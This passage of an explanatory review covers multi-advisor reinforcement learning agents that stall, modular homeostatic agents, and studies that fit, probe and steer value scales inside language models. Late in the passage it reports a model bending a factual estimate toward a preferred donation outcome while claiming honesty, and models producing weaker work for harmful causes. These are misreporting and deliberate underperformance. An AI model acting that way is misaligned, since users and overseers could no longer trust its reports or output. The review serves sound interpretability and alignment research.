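Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) studied designs of this kind in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, calling the subagents advisors. In the first version of the paper, they proved that the advisors' total can match a single learner's value throughout learning if every advisor has information about the whole situation and learns from the action with the highest total. Suppose the food advisor expects 2, the water advisor expects 1 and a single learner expects 3. The agent then gets 4 units of food and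 no water, and the task ends. If each learner corrects half of its error, the food advisor moves to 3 and the water advisor to 0.5, for a total of 3.5. The single learner also moves to 3.5. A researcher recording only the total could not tell the two designs apart at any stage of training.

### An agent that never moves

The agent can get stuck if each subagent instead calculates its Q-values as though it will control every later action. Suppose that going left gives one subagent a reward of 1, going right gives the other a reward of 1, and either move ends the task, but the agent can also wait. With γ at 0.9, each subagent gives waiting a Q-value of 0.9, because it assumes it will collect its own reward on the next step. The Q-values for waiting add up to 1.8, while those for going left or right add up to only 1. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and never moves.

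The table compares this agent with two others, assuming that they would go left after waiting.

| Design | Go left | Go right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner with the total reward | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Two subagents that forecast the agent's actual choices | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0.9 + 0 |
| Two subagents that each assume control | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0.9 + 0.9 |

Experience doesn't correct the mistake. Each time the agent waits, the left subagent updates its estimate for waiting using the best action it could take next, which is still to go left and is worth 1. The estimate therefore stays at 0.9 however long the agent has waited.

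An experimenter could read out a single total from each of the three designs. The last two both contain separate learners, but an observer could detect them from behaviour only in the last design, because that agent stalls.

Laroche and colleagues call a situation like this an *attractor*. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey in philosophy that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose. But the agent can stall even when one option is better. If going left gives a reward of 3 and going right gives 1, waiting has a value of 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 3.6, which is still more than 3. In general, the agent stalls if γ is greater than the larger reward's share of the two rewards combined. The threshold is 0.5 for equal rewards and 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1.

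An agent can also stall in a task that continues after it collects a reward. In another of their examples, there is a wall to the south and a piece of fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At γ = 0.9, such a step scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits two steps away and scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall forever.

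A low enough discount factor (γ) prevents this. Laroche and colleagues prove that, for an agent with four possible moves, a γ of one third or less is low enough, provided that the agent can undo every move, the outcomes are certain and there are no penalties. But with γ that low, a reward five steps away counts for less than half a percent of its value.

They tested several designs on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man in which the player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. When each advisor calculated values as if it would control the agent's later actions, the agent got stuck at high γ. At low γ it scored well, but its performance became unstable when the researchers added noise. When the advisors calculated values as if later actions would be random, there were no attractors, but the agent was poor at collecting fruit near the ghosts, since an agent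 moving at random there would often hit one. When the advisors used predictions of the agent's actual choices, the agent scored well even with noise.

All of these agents had several learners, so an agent that doesn't stall may still have several. Richman and colleagues found that hungry and thirsty mice kept eating and drinking instead of freezing between the spouts, but we can infer little from this about how many learners a mouse has.

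The separate Q-values are more informative. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained on a grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. In one agent, each component's Q-values were learned as if that component alone would choose all later actions. This agent stopped just below a treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. Its gold component predicted that the agent could still collect gold later, whereas taking the treasure would end the game. The prediction was false because the agent never went for the gold.

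Juozapaitis and colleagues also calculated exactly how much of each kind of reward the agents' behaviour would bring. Components that predicted reward as if they had control were far off, while the predictions in two designs that accounted for the whole agent's choices had almost no error. This suggests that researchers could test agents of unknown design by checking whether a component keeps predicting a reward that the agent never collects. Such a component may be predicting what would happen if it had control.

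### Four needs in one agent

Separate learners can also help an agent. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated agents with four bodily needs. The agents moved around a grid where each of four resources was most plentiful in a different place. An agent's internal level of each resource started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 at every step and had a target of 5. Each agent had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

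The unified agent had one network and a reward for bringing all four levels closer to their targets. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward for one level, and chose the action with the highest total Q-value. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The unified agent did better when it made random moves for longer at the start. The modular agent matched or beat the best unified agents with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module directs the agent, the others learn from the places it visits. When the food module leads the agent to food, for example, the water module learns about a part of the grid where it would not have led the agent.

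Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one of the internal levels at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The unified agent became worse at regulating the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent continued to regulate them well.

A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various environments. Modular agents explored without extra encouragement, coped with changing environments and kept regulating their needs well as the number of needs grew. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also concludes that the modular design appears to improve efficiency in complex environments.

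But the 2022 test with the fixed level may have disadvantaged the unified agent for a reason unrelated to the number of learners. Its reward depended on the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four errors, whereas each module's reward depended on the square of its own error. Suppose the agent is 3 units short of food and its other levels are on target. A unit of food then earns both the unified agent and the food module a reward of 9 − 4 = 5. If another level is stuck 15 units above its target, the same unit of food earns the unified agent only about 0.14, while the food module still gets 5. The unified agent may have performed poorly because its rewards were so small. A fairer comparison would give it the sum of the modules' rewards.

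The agent managed well even though its modules were also Q-learners. Each module calculated its values as though it would have control, which we might have expected to make the agent stall. One reason it didn't may be that γ was only 0.5, the value that worked best for the unified agent. At that value, a reward five steps away counts for about 3% of its full size, which reduces how much a module can overestimate future rewards.

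A unified agent can also reproduce complicated animal behaviour. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained simulated four-legged animals to walk and eat two kinds of food. Most of the animals' reward came from bringing two nutrient levels closer to a target, with small penalties for effort and bad posture.

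Biologists have found that animals differ in how they respond when their only food has the wrong balance of nutrients. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of protein and carbohydrate, and its only food contains twice as much protein as carbohydrate. It might stop at 12 units of protein and 6 of carbohydrate, the closest it can get to the target. It might stop at about 13.3 and 6.7, where the excess of protein equals the shortage of carbohydrate. Or it might eat until it has 10 units of protein and ignore the carbohydrate. Yoshida and colleagues modelled all three patterns by changing how the simulated body processed nutrients while keeping the same reward formula. Two animals can therefore balance nutrients differently because their bodies differ, even if the same formula defines their rewards.

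Yoshida and colleagues describe homeostasis as the only motive in this kind of learning. But their formula uses the squared distance from the target, which is the squared error in one nutrient plus the squared error in the other. The nutritional reward is therefore exactly the sum of two separate rewards. We could just as well describe the agent as having two drives and one set of behaviours that serves both, so knowing the design does not settle which description is right.

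### Drives that set limits

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, cite the success of modular agents as support for keeping several objectives separate. They accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one reward, but argue that a single reward fails when a drive works as a limit, since an animal has to keep variables such as its temperature within a survivable range.

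Suppose foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 4% risk of death, while hiding brings no food and no risk. If the animal must keep its average risk to 2%, it does best by foraging half the time. A reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk cannot guarantee this mix. If the penalty is below 2.5 units of food, the animal does best by always foraging, and if it is above 2.5, by always hiding. At exactly 2.5, every mix is equally good, so the animal has no reason to forage exactly half the time.

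If an animal kept to such a mixture, that would be some evidence that it was not simply maximising a weighted sum of food and safety. An experimenter would have to rule out that hunger built up while the animal hid and then drove it out to forage. Even then, the animal might have only one goal, such as eating as much as possible, and pursue it within a limit.

### Several value estimates in one agent

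A single agent can have several value estimates. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) took a standard agent with one policy for choosing actions and one total reward, and modified it to learn a separate Q-value for each component of that reward. In a simulated moon landing, for example, the components include a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and using the engines, and smaller rewards for staying upright and moving towards the landing pad.

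Each estimate learns from its own component, but all of them evaluate the same policy. The agent uses only their total to improve that policy. The researchers wanted to help programmers find out why an agent was failing. Across eight simulated tasks, their best version scored slightly higher than the standard agent.

MacGlashan and colleagues had to keep the component estimates consistent with one another. The standard agent has two copies of its value network and uses the lower prediction to avoid overestimating value. Suppose one copy predicts 3 for landing and 1 for staying upright, while the other predicts 1 and 4. The totals are 4 and 5, so the agent should use 4. Taking the lower prediction for each component instead gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is below both totals. A version that did this performed worse, so the researchers took all the predictions from whichever copy had the lower total.

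They also measured each component's *influence*, which is how much the agent's choice would change without it. A component can add a lot to the total and still have no influence. If staying upright adds 10 to the value of every action, removing it doesn't change which action is best. Likewise, a strong value signal in a brain for one kind of reward might have little effect on a particular choice.

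Influence also helped to explain why a simulated two-legged robot often stood still early in training. The robot's estimate for moving forward was close to zero, which was accurate, since it was hardly moving. This gave no sign of the conflict between separate learners found in the agent that waited forever, where each subagent kept predicting 0.9 and received nothing. The robot stood still because the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for walking. When MacGlashan and colleagues started with a very small penalty and gradually increased it, the robot made more progress early on.

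Predictions can also be inaccurate because the agent lacks information, rather than because it has separate learners. In the moon landing, the estimate for landing was wrong after touchdown because the simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. Giving the agent a measure of how long the spacecraft had been motionless greatly improved the prediction. Anyone who wants to treat a persistent error as evidence of a separate learner should first check whether the agent has enough information to predict correctly.

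Another test is to give one component sole control. Suppose an agent always goes left, and another reward lies two steps to the right. In an agent like MacGlashan and colleagues', the estimate for that reward gives the first step to the right a value of zero, because the agent would then turn back. With sole control, this component would have to learn more before it could reliably reach the reward. A subagent that had learned as if it would always have control would value the same step at 0.9 and go straight to the reward. But Russell and Zimdars's Sarsa subagents would also value the step at zero, even though each learns separately. The test detects components with their own plans, but can miss separate learners that estimate values under a shared policy.

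MacGlashan and colleagues' design has one policy but may have more than one goal. Programmers reward a spacecraft for staying upright because they expect this to help it land. The agent receives that reward whether or not staying upright helps it land, and would still have a reason to stay upright if landing were no longer rewarded. The reward for staying upright is therefore the target of a drive, although the programmers intended it as a means. MacGlashan and colleagues found that rewards of this kind kept a large influence throughout training, and suspected that the agent relied on them too much.

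The number of components can also depend on who divides up the reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to help explain a trained controller. The language model receives the code for the controller's reward and rewrites the single number as several named components. One analyst might list food as a single component and another might list sugar, fat and protein, but neither list changes how the controller behaves or what it learned during training.

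Components may not correspond to particular rewards. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) builds an agent's Q-value and its movements from several components, using the same weights for both. The weights depend on the agent's current goal, such as the direction it should move in. Suppose the two components of an action's value are 4 and 1. The action is worth 4 if the weights for one direction are 1 and 0, and 5 if the weights for another are 0.5 and 3. An experimenter who recorded these components would find several value signals whose weights changed with the agent's state, much as the weights on food and water change with hunger and thirst. But the components are combined into a single total, and none of them needs its own target.

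### An arbitrator with its own reward

Adding Q-values works well only if the subagents measure reward on comparable scales. In Simpkins and Isbell's simulated rabbit, the food module gains 1 for finding food and loses 0.1 on all other steps. The wolf module loses 1 for meeting the wolf and gains 0.1 on all other steps. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent that added the modules' Q-values performed worse.

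They also built an agent whose arbitrator has its own reward and learns which module to follow in each situation. The arbitrator ignores the size of the modules' Q-values, and the agent performed as well as before when the wolf module's rewards were ten times larger. This is a working example of the meta-level currency that Sripada describes, in which a brain compares its decision-making systems without comparing their scores. Rescaling the signal from one suspected drive could therefore help an experimenter tell whether an agent adds its drives' scores or chooses which drive to follow.

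This arbitrator's reward is 1 for finding food, 0.5 for avoiding the wolf without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Simpkins and Isbell call the goal "LiveLongProsper" and explain that the rabbit eats and avoids the wolf "to live longer", which makes the rabbit look like an agent with one goal and two ways of reaching it. But if the food stopped nourishing the rabbit, the arbitrator would still get 1 for finding it and would have no reason to stop using the food module. The programmers can see this in the reward function, but someone who can only watch the rabbit would need a test like the ones with saccharin.

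## Value readouts inside language models

Unlike the simulated rabbit, a large language model has no line of code that specifies its reward. Its developers train it first to predict text and then to behave as a helpful assistant, but neither stage produces a statement of what the finished model values. Researchers have therefore inferred a scale of value from the model's choices and then looked for that scale in its internal activity, as neuroscientists did with monkeys. With a model, researchers can record every artificial neuron and rerun any trial with one thing changed. When they write that a model prefers one thing to another, they mean that it reliably chooses the first.

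### Fitting a scale to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer. They ran each comparison 20 times, 10 times in each order, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

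They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the results. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%. If a parrot has a utility of 1 and a coffee mug 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible.

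Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by predicting choices they had left out of it. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices correctly, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets of outcomes formed a cycle.

The choices of large models therefore come close to a single ranking, but drives added together with fixed weights would produce one too. They would also produce exchange rates between goods. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of a good as a·ln(N) + b. If two goods both have an a of 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten units of the good with the lower b are worth one unit of the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o valued roughly ten American lives as much as one Japanese life. That exchange rate is no more evidence of a single purpose than the rats' trades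 between sugar and brain stimulation were. GPT-4o also discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as a committee of evaluators with different degrees of patience would.

These choices had no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. It rated the tasks on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. It estimated that a question's rating rose by 204 points if the model could answer it very helpfully and fell by 310 if the honest answer would be unwelcome. A question with both features is therefore rated 106 points below an otherwise similar question with neither, and a model should choose it over that question about 35% of the time.

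So a single rating can be a sum of separate terms in a language model as well. The terms might still serve one goal, since a model whose only goal was to please people would seek out helpful answers and avoid unwelcome ones. But Wang and colleagues also wrote questions that would call for the kinds of text the models produced when left free to write anything, and the models almost always chose these over questions that people had asked. It is less clear how a goal of pleasing people would explain that preference.

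### Reading a scale and using it

A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of thousands of activity levels. Mazeika and colleagues trained such probes to predict the fitted utilities. The probe did little better than chance in a small model, but in a large one it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They concluded that the larger models represent utility internally.

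A probe can read a quantity that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request. Its internal activity will distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, if only because the model has to represent what each request is about. A probe trained to predict the model's choices can then succeed by detecting harmful topics, even if the model never scores a request as good or bad.

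Researchers can test whether a model uses the probe's direction by *steering*, which means adding that direction to the model's activity and seeing whether its choices change. If they do, the direction can influence choices, but the model may not normally rely on it. To find out, researchers can remove the direction and see whether the model still makes the same choices.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did all of this with two models whose internal activity anyone can inspect, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real users' requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and chose which to complete, and the researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each task, following Mazeika and colleagues' approach. They trained a linear probe on 4,000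 tasks, used 1,000 to tune it and kept 1,000 to test it. The probe reads the model's activity at the end of the user's message, before the model writes anything. They call the probe's weights the *preference vector*.

To check that the probe wasn't just recognising topics, they tested it on topics left out of its training, and it still predicted well. It also beat a probe trained on the output of a separate program that encodes the content of text. They also gave the model a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. They then compared a biography that expressed an interest with one that expressed a dislike of the same thing. In 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that interest had the largest difference in probe score of 50 tasks.

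For the steering test, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activity while it processed one task and subtracted it while it processed the other. Each change was at most 6% of the typical size of the activity. The chance that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 1% with the strongest subtraction during that task to about 99% with the strongest addition. Using a random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large does not depend on the exact limit.

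On Qwen, the probe was more accurate but steering hardly worked.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation on topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Change in probability of choosing a task, from a 5% push against it to a 5% push towards it | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The Qwen steering test used only ten pairs of tasks, but much stronger steering did not help either. Qwen uses only some of its parts to process each piece of text, which may make steering in a single direction less effective. Whatever the reason, the result shows that a probe can read a model's preferences very accurately without giving researchers a way to change them.

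Even in Gemma, the preference vector is not essential. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the model's activity, only 1 to 2% of choices changed, fewer than when they removed a random direction. The effect may be small because the same information exists in many places. If ten parts of a network each add 0.1 to the score for option A, removing one leaves a total of 0.9 and the model still chooses A. Pushing that part down to −2 would bring the total to −1.1 and reverse the choice. Manipulating the vector is therefore an effective way to change Gemma's choices, but the vector may not be the main route by which Gemma normally chooses.

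Gilg and colleagues also found activity that encodes the choice itself. They showed Gemma the same two tasks in reverse order, copied its activity at the end of that message, and pasted it into a run with the original order. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller test, pasting the activity into a prompt with two unrelated tasks still reversed the choice about 31% of the time. Part of the copied activity therefore encoded which position to pick, which any agent with one output has to settle, however many goals it has.

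### The same vector in opposed personas

A language model can play different characters, or *personas*, that make different choices. Gilg and colleagues called the default one the Assistant and used prompts to create six others, including a mathematician, a slacker and an "evil" persona who enjoys making people suffer. Across the 6,000 tasks, the evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so the two tended slightly towards opposite preferences.

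A probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should predict the evil persona's choices no better than the correlation between the two personas' utilities would allow. But when the researchers applied the Assistant's probe to Gemma's activity as it played the evil persona, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with that persona's own utilities. They trained probes on all seven personas and tested each on the other six. Every probe predicted the target persona's utilities better than the similarity between the two personas could explain.

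The reading also reversed on harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and gave Gemma a reply that carried out the request. When Gemma played the Assistant, the probe scored the harmless conversations 4.52 points higher on average. When Gemma played the evil persona, the probe scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. The program that encodes text content did not show this reversal. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

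Steering along the Assistant's vector also controlled what the other personas chose. On average across the six personas, the chance of choosing a task rose from about 5% to about 95%. Steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the vector isn't just a measure of how well the model obeys its persona prompt. In open-ended conversation, steering in the positive direction made the evil persona more evil, but the Assistant stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale.

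The vector therefore seems to register roughly how favourable an option is to whichever persona is active. Because the same vector can track opposed sets of preferences, finding it in a model does not identify the model's goal. To learn what a persona wants, researchers have to find out what raises the reading.

The sharing is only partial. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. When Gilg and colleagues applied one persona's probe to another persona, its predictions were still closer to the first persona's preferences than to the second's. They also trained Qwen to be a sadist, rather than asking it to play one. The Assistant's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the Assistant's. In a smaller Llama model, however, a probe carried over to a version that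 other researchers had trained to give malicious advice. It is unresolved whether a new character trained into a model also gets a separate scale.

### Shared evaluation as a form of unity

Someone might reply that shared machinery for evaluating options is what makes an agent one agent. A person who loved cheese as a child and hates it now has presumably compared foods with the same brain regions throughout, and we still consider them one person. If Gemma compares options on the same scale whichever persona it adopts, it has something that outlasts each persona's preferences. The shared scale also matters in practice, because a single intervention changed the choices of every persona the researchers tested.

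This evidence deserves weight, but it supports only the claim that a model's personas share a scale for value. Personas that share a scale can still have opposite goals. The argument for a single goal would be stronger if all the personas also had some underlying preferences in common. Some writers picture personas as masks that a single agent wears, and Gilg and colleagues looked for signs that the Assistant was that agent. They took the part of each probe's predictions that neither the persona it was trained on nor the persona it was reading could explain, and compared it with the Assistant's preferences. This remainder resembled the Assistant's preferences slightly less than the mathematician's, and about as much as several other personas'. That counts against the Assistant being the underlying agent, but the test could miss an agent whose preferences were unlike those of all seven personas.

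Opposed personas are not strong evidence for a coalition of drives either. The members of a coalition share control at the same time, whereas a prompt usually gives control to one persona. The closest case to shared control came when Gilg and colleagues asked the evil persona what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, the model refused to play the part and recommended connection and growth. With positive steering, it praised betrayal and suffering. Two sets of preferences may have been competing to determine the reply, or the steering may have changed the score that a single evaluator gave to playing the role.

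### Predicting success and wanting it

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, also report signals in language models that look like those of the brain's reward system. They gave models problems with answers that a program could mark right or wrong, and trained a probe to predict, from a model's activity, whether its final answer would be right. They then removed inputs from the probe and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction. They call these *value neurons*.

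Xu and colleagues' *dopamine neurons* predict how each paragraph of reasoning changes the model's chance of success. The researchers estimated that chance by having the model finish the problem many times from the same point. If 30% of attempts succeed before a paragraph and 80% succeed after it, the change is +0.5. One such neuron became more active when the model found a key step and less active when it made a logical error.

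Before the model starts to answer, the value neurons predict success only moderately well. Given one problem that the model will solve and one that it won't, they score the first higher about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. Using only the length of the question gives 62%.

Xu and colleagues silenced the top 1% of value neurons in one model, one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested, while silencing random neurons barely changed it. In the one layer where they also tested factual recall, it stayed largely intact. So the model needs these neurons to reason well, but they might do something other than represent value. Xu and colleagues note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity, and they call the evidence preliminary.

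A model could predict success perfectly without wanting it, just as a student can know that an exam will go badly and not care. Xu and colleagues chose to count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. If they had done the opposite, the same neurons would have predicted failure equally well, so the prediction doesn't show which outcome the model favours. In the brain recordings, by contrast, researchers inferred value from what the monkeys chose.

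The dopamine neurons did help choose between lines of reasoning. When the researchers' search program generated four possible next paragraphs and kept the one with the best predicted change, average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when it picked at random. This shows that the information is good enough to guide reasoning, but not that the model uses it that way, because the program made the choice.

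An experimenter could distinguish a prediction of success from a signal of the model's goal by giving the model a reason to fail, such as by asking it to play a student who wants to be held back a year. If the value neurons still tracked the chance of a right answer while the model worked towards a wrong one, they would be tracking success as the researchers defined it. If they tracked the chance of a wrong answer, they would be closer to a signal of the model's goal.

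### Separate directions for separate values

Other researchers have looked for the individual values that contribute to a model's preferences. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a psychological theory that sorts human values into ten types, such as benevolence, power and tradition. For each type, they subtracted a model's average activity during replies that did not express the value from its average activity during replies that did. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity made the model express that value more strongly.

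They found each direction in two ways, using replies that the model gave without special instructions (*intrinsic* values) and replies that it gave after being told to prioritise the value (*prompted* values). The two directions for a value only partly overlapped. The part found only in the intrinsic direction made the model's wording more varied, while the part found only in the prompted direction made the model more obedient, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. A probe trained on a model that has been told what to value may therefore partly measure obedience. Gilg and colleagues avoided this problem by training their main probe without a persona prompt.

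Han and colleagues found ten separate directions because they looked for the ten values in the theory, so their result does not show that the model has ten separate drives. A model could also have separate directions for honesty and kindness even if it valued both only because they help people.

These directions are hard to change one at a time. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) studied four concerns in answers about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future generations. Among the directions best suited to steering, the overlap between any two ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. With an overlap of 0.7, a push of 1 towards social justice is also a push of 0.7 towards future generations.

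Pan and colleagues correct for this by adding a negative push along the direction of the value they want to leave unchanged. For two directions with an overlap of 0.7, the right mixture is a push of about 1.96 along social justice and −1.37 along future generations. The total push is then 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 ≈ 1 along social justice and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 ≈ 0 along future generations.

Other language models judged whether steering increased the emphasis on each concern. Without the correction, the steered answer put more emphasis on the intended concern in 55.2% of comparisons and on the other concerns in 49.4%. With the correction, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The correction widened the gap between the intended and unintended effects from about 6 percentage points to 14, mostly by suppressing the other concerns.

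Pan and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether a question involved each concern. The probes' directions barely overlapped with the best steering directions. Pan and colleagues describe the probe directions as having no causal effect, but in their comparison these steered about as well as the best steering directions did without the correction. They do show that the direction that best detects a value can differ from the one that best changes it.

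Spillover between values makes it harder to count a model's goals by changing one value and watching the rest. If pushing the model towards social justice also increases its concern for future generations, both values might serve a single goal, or the directions that represent them might overlap. Correcting the overlap doesn't show which is true, because the correction would suppress the increased concern for future generations in either case.

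Asking a model in words to express several values also causes difficulties. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models to express combinations of values at set strengths and found that a strongly requested value tended to dominate the others. This is a little like choosing whichever value scores highest, although the prompts may have changed only what the models wrote about.

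### Advice, effort and games

If a fitted scale describes what a model pursues, it should predict the model's behavior as well as its answers to questions about preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured five leading models' preferences among possible recipients of donations. All five gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and they more often refused to help when a less preferred recipient was involved. The results for effort were mixed. On a set of factual questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred recipient was involved, one was less accurate and two showed no difference. On longer tasks, preferences had no detectable effect on performance.

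Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested effort more directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices, then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which had either a high or a low utility for that model. Judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

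The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models had room to improve. When told to try harder, they produced better work in 25 of the 28 combinations and won 76.8% of comparisons on average. The promised outcomes could affect the work if they were bad enough. When the prize was funding for something clearly harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no such prize.

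An agent whose only goal was to follow instructions would produce most of this pattern. It would try harder when told to and ignore who benefits from the prize. But it should not do worse work for a harmful cause or let its preferences affect a factual estimate. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences do affect their estimates. The paper asked models for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and told them the answer would decide whether a donation went to a good cause or a bad one. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while asserting that it was being honest.

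In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. So preferences can affect effort in some settings, even though prizes had no such effect on writing.

The fitted scale can also change with the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to one-off preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The fit to the questions gives more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than the fit to the games does. Either the models weigh these things differently in games, or something other than their preferences affects how they answer or play. In both cases, a scale that fits one set of questions well is a poor basis for claims about the model's general preferences.

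### Making a preferred thing useless

Steering a model cannot show whether it has one goal or several, for the same reason that stimulating the monkeys' value cells could not. Telling these apart requires a version of the saccharin test, in which something the model prefers becomes useless for its supposed purpose.

Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing whether language models value some situations only as means to others. They used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. Suppose one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other does so 20% of the time. If the endings are worth 1 and 0 and the starts matter only as means, the starts should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better than smaller models' did. The fit was poor when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic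 ones.

Larger models therefore tend to value a situation according to what usually follows from it. An animal with a drive for sweetness would do much the same, since sweetness usually comes with calories. To find out whether the situation also has value of its own, an experimenter would have to get the model to predict that nothing good will follow from it this time.

Wang and colleagues found that their models preferred well-written questions, perhaps because a clear question is easier to answer helpfully. An experimenter could test this by offering pairs in which the badly written question comes from someone who needs the answer and the well-written one is an automatic test message whose answer nobody will read. The experimenter would first check that the model can correctly predict which answer would help someone. If the model still chose the well-written question, and the preference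 vector still gave it the higher score, good writing would seem to matter to the model apart from its usefulness. The experimenter would also need to vary the wording used to explain the two questions to the model, in case it was only guessing which choice the experimenter wanted.

Retraining allows a further test. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to adopt the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. But this training changed many preferences together. A test for a single goal would weaken only the supposed end, such as helping users, and leave the model's beliefs about what helps them unchanged. If the model preferred clear questions only as a means to helping users, that preference should weaken too. Because changes to one value spill over into others, the experimenter would also have to retrain an unrelated value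 with a similar overlap and show that this had less effect on the preference. None of these research groups has reported either experiment.
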